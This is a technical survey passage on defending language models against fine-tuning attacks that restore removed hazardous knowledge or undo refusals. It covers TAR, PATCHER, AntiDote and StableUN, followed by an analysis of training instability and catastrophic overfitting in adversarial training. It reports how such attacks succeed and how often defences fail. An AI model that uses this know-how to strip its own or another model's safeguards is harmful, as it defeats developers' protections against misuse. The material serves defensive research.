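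All these defences assume that the finished weights stay fixed. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the effect of changing them, by fine-tuning unlearned models on two examples from the forget set for up to 20 steps. For methods without LAT, this restored on average 74.7% of the hazardous knowledge that unlearning had removed, compared with 59.9% for the same methods with LAT. Training against changes to activations thus gave only partial protection against changes to the weights.

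## Simulated attacks on weights

To protect a model against fine-tuning, a developer can simulate changes to the weights themselves. The aim is to find weights that are useful as released and stay safe after an attack:

minimise a · average of H(attack(θ)) + b · R(θ) over θ

Here θ is the released weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a fine-tuning attack. H is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is harmless, and R is the preservation loss. The average covers the attacks the developer simulates, and a and b set the balance between the two losses. R depends only on the released weights, since the developer doesn't need an attacked model to stay useful.

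### Early versions

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make a pretrained model as hard to teach a harmful task as an untrained one. They tested their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), on short professional biographies with gendered pronouns removed. The model had to identify each person's profession while remaining hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. In each round, MLAC simulated several steps of fine-tuning on gender. It then changed the starting weights to raise the attacker's loss, averaged over those steps, and to lower the loss on professions.

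Training against 16-step attacks kept the model's performance at gender identification close to that of an untrained model, even when attackers took up to 1,000 steps and tried 50 combinations of settings. Training against an attacker who took no steps gave no protection. However, the model was a tiny version of the language model BERT, and the harmful task had only two possible answers.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to small image classifiers and image generators with a method called SOPHON. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON to the language model Llama-3-8B but never got a usable model. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell to between 23% and 27%, about the level of guessing. Their adaptation of MLAC kept accuracy between 36% and 49%, but attacks still restored much of the model's hazardous biology knowledge.

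### How TAR trains a model

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. To remove hazardous knowledge, they assign a fixed random vector to each token, the word or word fragment that the model reads as one unit. They then train the model so that its hidden states on hazardous text point along these vectors, while cross-entropy on the retain set protects other abilities. This safeguard doesn't have to resist fine-tuning. The second phase adds that resistance, with five steps in each update:

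1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along this run, for example every fourth step, compute the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attacker did not train on.
3. Average these gradients and apply them to the weights from before the attack. This is the straight-through estimate described earlier.
4. Compute the gradient of the preservation loss at the weights from before the attack.
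5. Take one step that combines the two gradients, and discard the attacked copy.

The preservation loss also has two parts, the cross-entropy on retain data and the squared distance between the model's current hidden states and those it had after the first phase.

Because the loss is computed at several points, a single run can simulate attacks of many lengths. Even so, 750 updates with one run each take 48,000 simulated attack steps. For biology, the developers drew each attack from a set of six that differed in their data and learning rates. They added one type of attack to the set after similar attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. With this type included, accuracy on hazardous questions after attacks of that type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and average accuracy after all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The protection therefore depended heavily on whether the developers had anticipated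 the attack.

### Why entropy worked better than cross-entropy

When Tamirisa and colleagues used the negative of the attacker's cross-entropy as the tamper-resistance loss, it delayed the simulated attacker by only a few steps. When they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, entropy eventually stayed high throughout the run. They describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss curve at a high value, rather than only raising its starting point.

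In the earlier quadratic example, moving the released weights away from the attacker's minimum raises the attacker's initial loss but only delays the attack. In the steep direction, each attack step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so 35% of the added loss is left after five steps and about a millionth after 64. A lasting defence has to change the attacker's optimisation path, for example by leading it into a region where the loss is flat.

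As in unlearning, negated cross-entropy has its largest gradient when the model gives the answer a low probability, so it gives the developer the strongest signal early in the attack, before the answer has returned. Entropy has its largest gradient when the answer is still likely, so its signal is strongest later, once the attack is succeeding. This probably explains much of the difference. Capping the cross-entropy, as Tamirisa and colleagues did, keeps the loss from growing without limit but doesn't strengthen the signal late in the attack.

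High entropy also limits what the attacker can achieve. If a model assigns equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary, its cross-entropy is log 128,256, or about 11.8, whatever the correct token is. In one test on biology, the attacked model's entropy stayed close to this maximum for about 200 steps, three times the length of the simulated attacks. The attacker's cross-entropy stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps. The same attack on a model protected by an ordinary unlearning method succeeded in under 20 steps.

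### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology and 24 each on chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the attacks took 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions. "General knowledge" means the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazardous field.

| Field and safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge before attack | Hazardous knowledge after attack (average) |
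|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology: RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology: TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry: none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry: RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry: TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity: none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity: RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity: TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

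Fine-tuning almost completely undid RMU, while TAR kept accuracy near chance after most attacks. TAR was less reliable against low-rank fine-tuning and some learning rates not used in its training. These failures are easy to miss in the averages, but they matter because a real attacker needs only one method that works. TAR's protection was consistent for 500 steps, but independent testers were the first to find that at 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the attack data.

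TAR reduced general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average. In biology, more than half of the loss came from the initial safeguard, which lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 59.7%. Tamper-resistance training then lowered it to 54.7%. With a quarter of the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, general knowledge stayed at 62.5%, and accuracy on hazardous questions was 39.9% after attacks. Using the full weight lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by a further 4.7 points but also lowered general knowledge by a further 7.8 points.

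Leaving out the initial safeguard also kept general knowledge at 62.5%, and the model resisted attacks almost as well. But it answered 47.3% of hazardous biology questions correctly before any attack, compared with 35.5% after an attack. The tamper-resistance loss measures harm only in attacked models, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make the released model safe.

When TAR kept a model's hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too. This doesn't matter to the developer if the user is an attacker, but a legitimate user whose data happened to include hazardous material could also ruin the model. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. For example, training the biology-protected model on economics raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

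TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues used a preference loss so that the model would still favour refusals over harmful answers after an attack. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the original model. Before those attacks, however, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 14.7% on the original, and TAR lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

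### One worst-case step

Simulating dozens of attack steps for every update is expensive. Sharpness-aware unlearning, which dates from 2025, replaces the fine-tuning run with a single step of fixed length. It adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training method that looks for weights around which the loss changes little. If L is the forget loss, the simulated attacker solves

maximise L(θ + δ) over all δ no longer than ρ

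The attack budget here is the distance ρ, not a number of steps. Over short distances the loss is nearly linear, so the worst displacement has length ρ and points along the gradient:

δ = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖

The developer then computes the gradient at θ + δ and applies it to θ. This takes about two gradient computations per update instead of one. Since L(θ + δ) is approximately L + ρ‖∇L‖, the method lowers the forget loss and also penalises large gradients, which would let an attacker raise that loss quickly. In experiments on the WMDP and MUSE unlearning benchmarks, the method made relearning harder.

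Treating the displacement δ as fixed when computing the gradient is easier to justify in sharpness-aware unlearning than in TAR. In sharpness-aware unlearning, the attacker maximises the same loss that the developer minimises, so by Danskin's theorem the gradient is exact whenever δ is the unique maximiser. The theorem doesn't apply to TAR, because its simulated attacker fine-tunes on harmful data and so optimises a different objective. However, TAR's attacker is more realistic.

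### Several neighbouring models

*Beyond Sharp Minima* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces StableUN, which evaluates the model at more points around its current weights. StableUN first takes a trial forgetting step, then applies two of four possible changes to the resulting model: a fixed-length step along the gradient, a step proportional to the gradient, random noise, or averaging with recent versions of the model. It computes one gradient from the forget loss on the changed models and another from the retain loss after the trial step, adding half of the original forget loss to each loss.

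When the two gradients conflict, StableUN removes the part of the forgetting gradient that opposes the retention gradient and adds the rest to the retention gradient. BLUR, by contrast, modifies the retention gradient to protect forgetting. Compared with simply adding the gradients, StableUN's projection raised MMLU accuracy from 51.0% to 55.6% with one base method and from 54.3% to 56.1% with another. Resistance to relearning fell slightly with one method and rose slightly with the other.

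Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning stops at sharp minima, where small changes to the weights quickly restore the forgotten knowledge. They measure sharpness by how much the forget loss can rise within a small radius of the current weights. Gradient ascent's loss has no minimum, so in that case they are mostly measuring how steep the slope still is when training stops. Either way, the model is vulnerable to relearning. After gradient ascent, its accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 27.1%, but fine-tuning on 40 examples from the forget set raised it to between 38% and 51%.

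StableUN usually reduced this recovery. On the MUSE news articles, the model trained with RMU scored 53.6 on forgotten knowledge after a relearning attack, compared with 25.1 when StableUN was added. Adding StableUN also raised the score on retained knowledge slightly, from 25.8 to 28.3, still well below the original model's 55.0. With NPO, StableUN hardly changed the score on forgotten knowledge after relearning (50.2 without it and 50.8 with it), but the model reproduced much less of the articles' text.

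General damage to the model may explain part of the protection. When Wu and colleagues added only the loss on changed models to gradient ascent, relearning restored 0.16 points of hazardous knowledge, but MMLU accuracy fell to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. Adding the retain loss raised MMLU accuracy to 36.6%, and recovery was still low at 0.12 points. The results with NPO are more convincing, because recovery fell from 4.98 to 1.23 points while MMLU accuracy fell only from 46.8% to 45.4%.

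The radius ρ is also surprisingly small. Wu and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁷ and trained only low-rank adapters. If the adapters have four million weights, one step of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ moves them a total distance of about 0.02, or 200,000 times ρ. Yet reducing ρ to 10⁻⁸ raised recovery from 0.12 to 8.23 points. It is hard to see how such tiny displacements could represent an attack, or why reducing ρ further should matter so much. The paper also reports the same figures for hazardous biology in one table and for cybersecurity in another, so at least one label must be wrong.

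### A network that generates attacks

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the language model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a low-rank patch for one layer in a single pass. The patch has the same form as BLADE's adapters.

Training alternates between the two networks, so the attack can adapt as the defence improves. In the attack phase, the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make the model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. In the defence phase, the developer freezes the hypernetwork and trains separate low-rank adapters so that the patched model still prefers the safe answer.

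AntiDote's preservation loss combines cross-entropy on general tasks with KL divergence from the base model. AntiDote computes this loss without the patch, just as TAR computes its own on unattacked weights. Sanyal and colleagues claim that this lets the model learn safety and usefulness as independent skills, but both losses act on the same adapters and can conflict.

They also present the hypernetwork as a way to avoid the biased gradients of first-order methods. It gives the developer an attack that is easy to differentiate, but a real attacker fine-tunes the weights over many steps. A low-rank patch that depends on the prompt may be a poor model of the result, in which case the method replaces error in the gradient with error in the simulated attack.

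Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten protected models on data containing 20% harmful examples. With AntiDote, the largest model, which has 27 billion weights, gave unsafe answers to 9.8% of harmful test prompts, compared with 44.2% after ordinary safety training, 33.0% with TAR and 13.5% with Booster, a defence that simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning. AntiDote also had the highest accuracy on benign tasks for that model, at 95.3%.

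AntiDote didn't lead every comparison, although the paper's text suggests that it did. Booster was slightly safer on one of the ten models. In a separate experiment that mixed harmful examples with school mathematics problems, 8.8% of AntiDote's answers were unsafe, compared with 6.5% for Booster. On a model with 12 billion weights, AntiDote used 73.6 gigabytes of memory and Booster used 82.5.

### One long attack, reused many times

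PATCHER, the method of *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the long fine-tuning run but carries it out much less often. The simulated attacker takes 300 steps on harmful answers. The developer subtracts the starting weights from the attacked weights to get a displacement δ, and then reuses δ for 1,000 defence steps. Each defence step lowers

α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

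where L is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful prompts and α is normally 0.5. The displacement stays fixed while θ changes. After 1,000 steps, the developer simulates a new attack from the current weights, and repeats the cycle 15 times.

The table compares the work each method does to simulate attacks. It leaves out the gradients that each method computes to preserve ability.

| Method | Simulated attack | Attack work per defence update |
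|---|---|---|
| TAR | 64 steps of fine-tuning | 64 fine-tuning steps and about 16 gradients |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | One worst-case step of fixed length | One extra gradient |
| StableUN | Two changed versions of a trial model | Two or three extra gradients |
| AntiDote | A generated low-rank patch | One patch, plus training for the hypernetwork |
| PATCHER | Displacement from 300 steps of fine-tuning | 0.3 fine-tuning steps and one extra gradient |

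In a test on the same equipment, ordinary safety training took 1 hour and 35 gigabytes of memory. PATCHER took 2.25 hours and 44 gigabytes to complete 15,000 defence steps, while TAR took 2.5 hours and 71 gigabytes to complete 250 updates. A version of PATCHER that simulates attacks on separate processors while the defence continues took 1.55 hours but needed 91 gigabytes in total.

PATCHER has no separate loss to preserve general ability. The term L(θ) keeps the released model safe, but its data are again safe answers to harmful prompts. The paper measures usefulness after further fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data were a general instruction dataset, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for a model given ordinary safety training.

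### What PATCHER's error bounds guarantee

PATCHER uses the first-order estimate, so its gradient differs from the true one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* measures this difference by the relative error σ, the length of the difference divided by the length of the true gradient. A small enough step is certain to improve the defence if σ is below 1, but may weaken it if σ is above 1.

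One bound covers a mismatch between the simulated attack, with T_train steps, and the real one, with T_test steps:

σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + terms of order η²

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the attacker's loss and the safety loss, and G bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the safety gradient. The error can grow with the length of the real attack and with the number of steps missing from the simulation. Simulating a longer attack reduces only the error from missing steps. The rest comes from ignoring how the attacker's path depends on its starting point, and remains even if the simulated and real attacks are identical.

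The other bound covers the reuse of a displacement for k defence steps, assuming that the simulated and real attacks both take T steps:

σ ≤ B + η²M₋M₊Tk + terms of order η³, where B = (1 − ηM₋)^(−T) − 1

Reuse adds an error that grows with both T and k, but is proportional to the square of the learning rate. B is the error without reuse.

These bounds are not very informative at PATCHER's actual settings. The learning rate is 10⁻⁵ and the test attack takes 2,000 steps, so the leading term of B is 0.02M₋, which is below 1 only if M₋ is below 50. The full expression for B lowers this limit to about 35. Training uses 300-step attacks, and including that mismatch lowers the limit to about 19 if M₊G equals M₋. The paper doesn't measure any of these quantities for its models.

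In the steep direction of the quadratic example, the first-order estimate after 64 steps is about 850 times the true value. The formula for B gives almost exactly that error, so the problem is not just a loose bound. The estimate can be this wrong when the attacker's loss curves strongly.

Reuse matters less when curvature is low. With T = 2,000 and k = 1,000, the reuse term is 0.0002M₋M₊. At a curvature of 35 for both losses, this adds about 0.25 to an error that has already reached 1. At a curvature of 100, the two leading terms both equal 2.

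The proofs also assume plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW, which rescales gradients. If a weight's gradients are typically around 0.0001, AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ moves it about as far as gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The calculation with η = 10⁻⁵ therefore doesn't describe these runs. The bounds may explain why someone would try longer attacks and reuse them, but experiments have to show whether this works.

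### Which settings mattered

PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack had only 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the number rose to 300, and further increases helped less. The paper says this closely matches its first bound, but the match is weak. Going from 50 to 300 steps reduces the mismatch with a 2,000-step attack only from 1,950 steps to 1,700. The bound falls linearly as simulated steps are added, so going from 300 to 550 should help as much as going from 50 to 300. A simpler explanation is that 50 steps do not move the model far enough to show the developer what a successful attack looks like. The paper suggests that gains level off because the training and test attacks use different data.

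Shorter reuse gave better protection than the main settings. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled after an attack, for three sets of test prompts.

| Defence steps per displacement | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Raising α, the weight on the attacked model, made attacks steadily less successful. But at α = 1 training became unstable, and the released model could produce incoherent answers. The loss then evaluates the model only at θ + δ, after the attack has been added, so nothing requires the model to work at the released weights θ. Measurements support this explanation. With large α, the loss on safe answers was much lower with the displacement δ than without it. TAR without its initial safeguard had a similar weakness, since it was safer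 after an attack than before one.

### Results for PATCHER and a dispute about TAR

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tests PATCHER against full fine-tuning, in which the attacker can change every weight. The main attack runs for 2,000 steps on data in which 20% of the examples are harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils afterwards.

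| Model and defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama3-8B: safety training | 90.7% | 48.3% | 91.3% |
| Llama3-8B: TAR | 80.8% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama3-8B: PATCHER | 56.4% | 26.0% | 55.5% |

Models trained with PATCHER fulfilled the smallest share of requests throughout, although the larger model still fulfilled more than half on two of the three sets. Protection also depended on the attacker's data. When the attacker used one unfamiliar dataset, the smaller model fulfilled 71.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 76.1% after safety training alone. Changing the attacker's learning rate could raise the average over the three sets to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% after safety training alone.

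The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. The main results use ratings from the language model Qwen3-Max. On the smaller model, PATCHER's rate of harmful answers was 59% lower than that of ordinary safety training by these ratings, averaged over the three sets. With four other judges, it was only 22% to 27% lower. They rated PATCHER's answers only somewhat less harmful than Qwen3-Max did, but found far fewer harmful answers after ordinary safety training. A person who checked a sample of Qwen3-Max's ratings agreed with 74% to 81% of those that called an answer harmful. PATCHER still came first with every judge, but the main results probably overstate how much it helps.

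Training against changes to the weights also helped against harmful prompts. A search for adversarial suffixes succeeded on 15.0% of requests with PATCHER and 47.0% with latent adversarial training. When another language model rewrote the requests, the two defences did about equally badly, with attacks succeeding on 53.5% and 55.0% of requests.

The poor results for TAR conflict with earlier work. TAR did worse than plain safety training on both Qwen models. It did better on two of the three sets on Llama3-8B, where the researchers used the officially released version. Sanyal and colleagues found TAR safer than plain safety training on all ten of their models.

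Differences in set-up could explain part of this. TAR is meant to strengthen a model that already has a safeguard, but the comparison with PATCHER started from models without safety training. Safety training then ran for 15,000 steps and TAR for 250 updates. The weight on TAR's tamper-resistance loss was also 4.0 in the comparison, while Tamirisa and colleagues report using 0.1 to protect refusals. The results for the Qwen models therefore show that TAR is hard to transfer to a new model and budget, but not that a well-tuned version would be worse than no tamper-resistance training.

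Booster's results conflict in the same way. It was one of the strongest defences in AntiDote's tests, but under full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did slightly worse than safety training on all three sets. The comparison with PATCHER didn't include AntiDote, so it is unclear whether training against generated low-rank patches protects a model when an attacker can change every weight.

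## Why two-level training becomes unstable

Two-level training, as in TAR or PATCHER, is fragile because each level changes the problem the other is solving. Common failures include vanishing or exploding derivatives, unbounded losses and oscillating multipliers. A simulated attacker can also settle on the wrong solution, the two levels can keep reacting to each other without converging, the model can learn to defeat only one particular attack, and an optimiser can mix up two opposed objectives.

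### Inner solutions that jump

Suppose that a single number y describes the attacked model. Near −1 the attack has failed, and near +1 it has restored the harmful knowledge. The developer controls x, and the attacker minimises

G = (y² − 1)²/4 − xy

This loss has two local minima in y. The left one is lower when x is negative and the right one is lower when x is positive, so the best y jumps from about −1 to about +1 as x increases past zero.

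A simulated attacker who starts at −1 and uses gradient descent does not follow the jump, because the left valley gets shallower but does not disappear until x reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. At x = 0.3, descent stops at y = −0.79 with a loss of 0.27, and the developer concludes that the defence works. An attacker who started on the right would reach y = 1.13 and a loss of −0.32.

The hypergradient does not indicate this in advance. By the implicit formula, the slope dy/dx is 1/(3y² − 1), which equals 0.5 in both valleys when x is zero. In the left valley, the slope grows without limit only as x approaches 0.385, where that valley vanishes and the attacker moves to y = 1.15. If later attacks continue from that point, lowering x does not return the attacker to the left valley until x reaches −0.385.

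A limited attack budget can hide the problem for longer. At x = 0.4 the left valley is gone, but the loss is almost flat around y = −0.58. With a step size of 0.1, an attacker who starts at y = −1 is still near −0.6 after 64 steps and needs about 170 steps to pass zero.

The usual remedy is to run the attack from several starting points and keep the most successful run. Mądry and colleagues could use 100,000 starting points per image because an attack on one image takes little compute. Fine-tuning a large language model that many times would take too much compute.

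No general method can guarantee that the simulated attacker finds the best attack. If a loss over ten dimensions is flat except for one well that spans a tenth of the range in each dimension, the well could be in any of ten billion cells, and measuring the loss in an empty cell rules out only that cell. Minimising a general non-convex loss is NP-hard for related reasons. Gradient descent often works on real training losses because they have more structure, but a failed attack is still weak evidence that no attack would succeed.

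### Inner solutions that depend on history

An inner problem can also have many equally good solutions. Let the attacked model have two weights, y₁ and y₂, let x be an angle, and let the inner loss be

(y₁ cos x + y₂ sin x − 1)²

For any x, this loss is zero along a line. At x = 90°, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (0, 1). If the solver first converges at 0°, reaching (1, 0), and continues from there at 90°, it reaches (1, 1). If x turns gradually from 0° to 90° and the solver converges again after each small change, it reaches (1.57, 1). All three solutions have zero inner loss at x = 90°, but their outer losses may be very different.

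Vicol and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, call the first procedure a cold start and the other two warm starts. They show that warm starts keep the inner solution close to earlier ones. When both losses are quadratic, cold starts lead to the smallest outer parameters that solve the problem. The type of hypergradient approximation also introduces a bias. According to *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023), Vicol and colleagues conclude that warm starts lead to overfitting and leak information. Such a leak can happen in the example because y₁ still depends partly on the earlier value of x.

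AntiDote's attack network keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. This saves computation, but the defence may then be fitted to one attacker's history. Real attackers download the finished weights and have no such history, so the developer should also test the defence against a newly initialised attack network. TAR makes a new copy of the current weights for each simulated attack, so it resembles a cold start, though it stops after 64 steps.

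### Players that circle the solution

Even when each player has an obvious next move, the two together may never settle. The standard example is

minimise over x, maximise over y: xy

The solution is (0, 0). If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. This step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the current point, so it increases the distance from the solution by a factor of √(1 + η²). Smaller steps slow this growth but do not stop it. With η = 0.1, the players go around the solution about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start.

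If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, their distance from the solution stays within about 5% of its starting value. They no longer drift away, but they don't converge either.

The extragradient method converges. Each player first takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original position, so the update accounts for where the other player is heading. In the example, the distance falls to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps, but each step requires two gradient computations.

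Another approach is to let the inner player, here the attacker, move faster. Suppose the loss is −x² + 2xy − y²/2, where the defender chooses x to minimise it and the attacker chooses y to maximise it. The attacker's best reply is y = 2x, which reduces the loss to x², so the defender should choose x = 0. But while y is fixed, the −x² term lowers the loss as x moves away from zero. If both players use a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows a few hundredfold in 100 steps. If the attacker's step size is four times as large, the distance shrinks several hundredfold instead. With the defender's step size kept at 0.1, training converges when the attacker's is between 2.5 and about 24 times as large.

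With the loss xy, a faster attacker only speeds up the divergence, because there is no −y²/2 term to give the attacker a single best reply. If y²/2 is subtracted from xy, simultaneous steps of 0.1 shrink the distance from the equilibrium to about 1% of its initial value in 100 steps. A proximal term can add this kind of damping to a simulated attack.

Convergence guarantees cover only well-behaved cases. If the loss is convex in x and concave in y, extragradient with small enough steps converges to a solution. If the loss is only strongly concave in y, the outer player can reach a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss is close to zero, provided the inner player learns fast enough. Neither result applies when the attacker is a neural network, as in AntiDote, or when the players optimise unrelated losses.

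When a method starts a new attack for every update, no attacker persists between updates, so the attacker and defender cannot cycle by adapting to each other. The defender can still alternate between two defences, each of which undoes the other. Training against a mixture of attacks, as TAR does, makes this alternation less likely.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Some failures do not show up in the training metrics. Single-step adversarial training, such as FAST-AT, uses one large attack step. The basic version of this step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), starts from the clean image and moves every pixel by the full 8/255. Partway through training, the model's accuracy under multi-step attacks can suddenly fall to almost zero while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even rises. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, made FAST-AT erratic at 16/255.

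Suppose that the loss along the attack direction is δ(8 − δ)/4, where δ is the size of the perturbation on the scale from 0 to 255. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so a single-step attacker moves to the largest permitted perturbation, δ = 8. The loss there is zero, the same as on the clean image, so training has nothing to correct. An attacker who takes steps of 2 stops at δ = 4, where the loss is 4. One large step is the best attack only if the loss is close to linear over the permitted range, and a model trained against that step can lower its loss by becoming non-linear.

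Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, credit Wong, Rice and Kolter with identifying the failure in 2020. Wong and his co-authors found that starting the attack from a random point could prevent it. In the same year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed gradient alignment, the penalty used in FAST-AT-GA:

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels and η is a random permitted perturbation. The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way, as they do if the loss is linear. In the example, the slope is 2 at the start of the step and −2 at the end.

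Differentiating this penalty is slow because it requires second derivatives. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than 20 methods with the same networks and settings. On CIFAR-10, gradient alignment took 5,612 seconds, compared with 1,902 for FGSM with a random start. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, it took 35,944 seconds. Multi-step training took only 28,573 seconds, even though single-step methods are meant to be faster.

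### FGSM-PCO

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, describe the failure as a collapse of the inner problem. Once the single-step attack stops working, the outer problem trains on harmless images, and nothing in the usual procedure repairs the attack. FAST-BAT responds by changing the inner problem. Their own method, FGSM-PCO, keeps each image's perturbed version from the previous epoch (one pass through the training data) and mixes it with a new one:

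training image = λ · old + (1 − λ) · (old + 2δ)

Here δ is a new FGSM step of 8/255, and λ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class after that step. The formula simplifies to old + 2(1 − λ)δ. When λ is 0.5, the new step has its normal size. If the attack has stopped working and λ is 0.95, the new step shrinks to a tenth of its normal size, so the model trains on nearly the same image as in the previous epoch, when the attack may still have worked.

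FGSM-PCO also adds a loss term meant to keep the model's predictions consistent before and after mixing. However, part of that term is printed with a minus sign, so it rewards a difference between the predictions on the mixed image and on the new one.

There is good evidence that FGSM-PCO prevents collapse. Wang and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-100 ten times with each method. Plain FGSM and FGSM with a random start collapsed in all ten runs, gradient alignment collapsed in nine, and a method that reuses earlier perturbations collapsed in six. FGSM-PCO never collapsed, although with only ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

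Avoiding a collapse did not always make the model robust. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack from Pan and Yao's comparison. LIET is a single-step method that removes label information during training, and the multi-step row includes weight averaging.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Gradient alignment | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
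| FGSM-PCO | 48.5% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Multi-step training | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

FGSM-PCO had some of the highest accuracies on clean images, at 64.5% on CIFAR-100 and 59.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, so it may have traded robustness for clean accuracy under these settings. Pan and Yao, who chose the common settings, also helped develop LIET, the best single-step method on the two harder datasets. Their code is public, so the comparison is easy to check.

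### What happens during the collapse

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that when training collapses, the model almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, with the attack's pattern as the trigger. That would explain why a collapsed model can classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label to the model.

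Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed model against single-step attacks of different sizes. It was accurate at some sizes and failed at others, including much smaller ones. They call this epsilon overfitting, after the usual symbol for the size limit.

Their method, SORA, adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. It compares the pixel gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it, which training can compute at almost no extra cost. For a quadratic loss, the best step is

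step taken / (1 − v)

where v is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it, both measured along the attack direction. In the example, v is −1 after a step of 8, so the formula gives 4, which is exactly where the loss peaks. In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, caps the result at 16/255, and uses a running average of v from earlier batches. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and this value.

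The differences were largest on PathMNIST, a set of biomedical images. SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier methods that do well on standard datasets reached 1.9% each. Teymourian and colleagues stress the value of varied perturbations, but the step-size rule contributed most in their component test. Accuracy under a ten-step attack hardly changed without random sampling (45.4% against 45.6%) but fell to 17.2% without the step-size rule.

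Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a multi-step attack fell from 0.82 to zero.

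Pan also saved a running average of the weights, and its accuracy under the ten-step attack stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. On a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the optimiser back towards the averaged weights.

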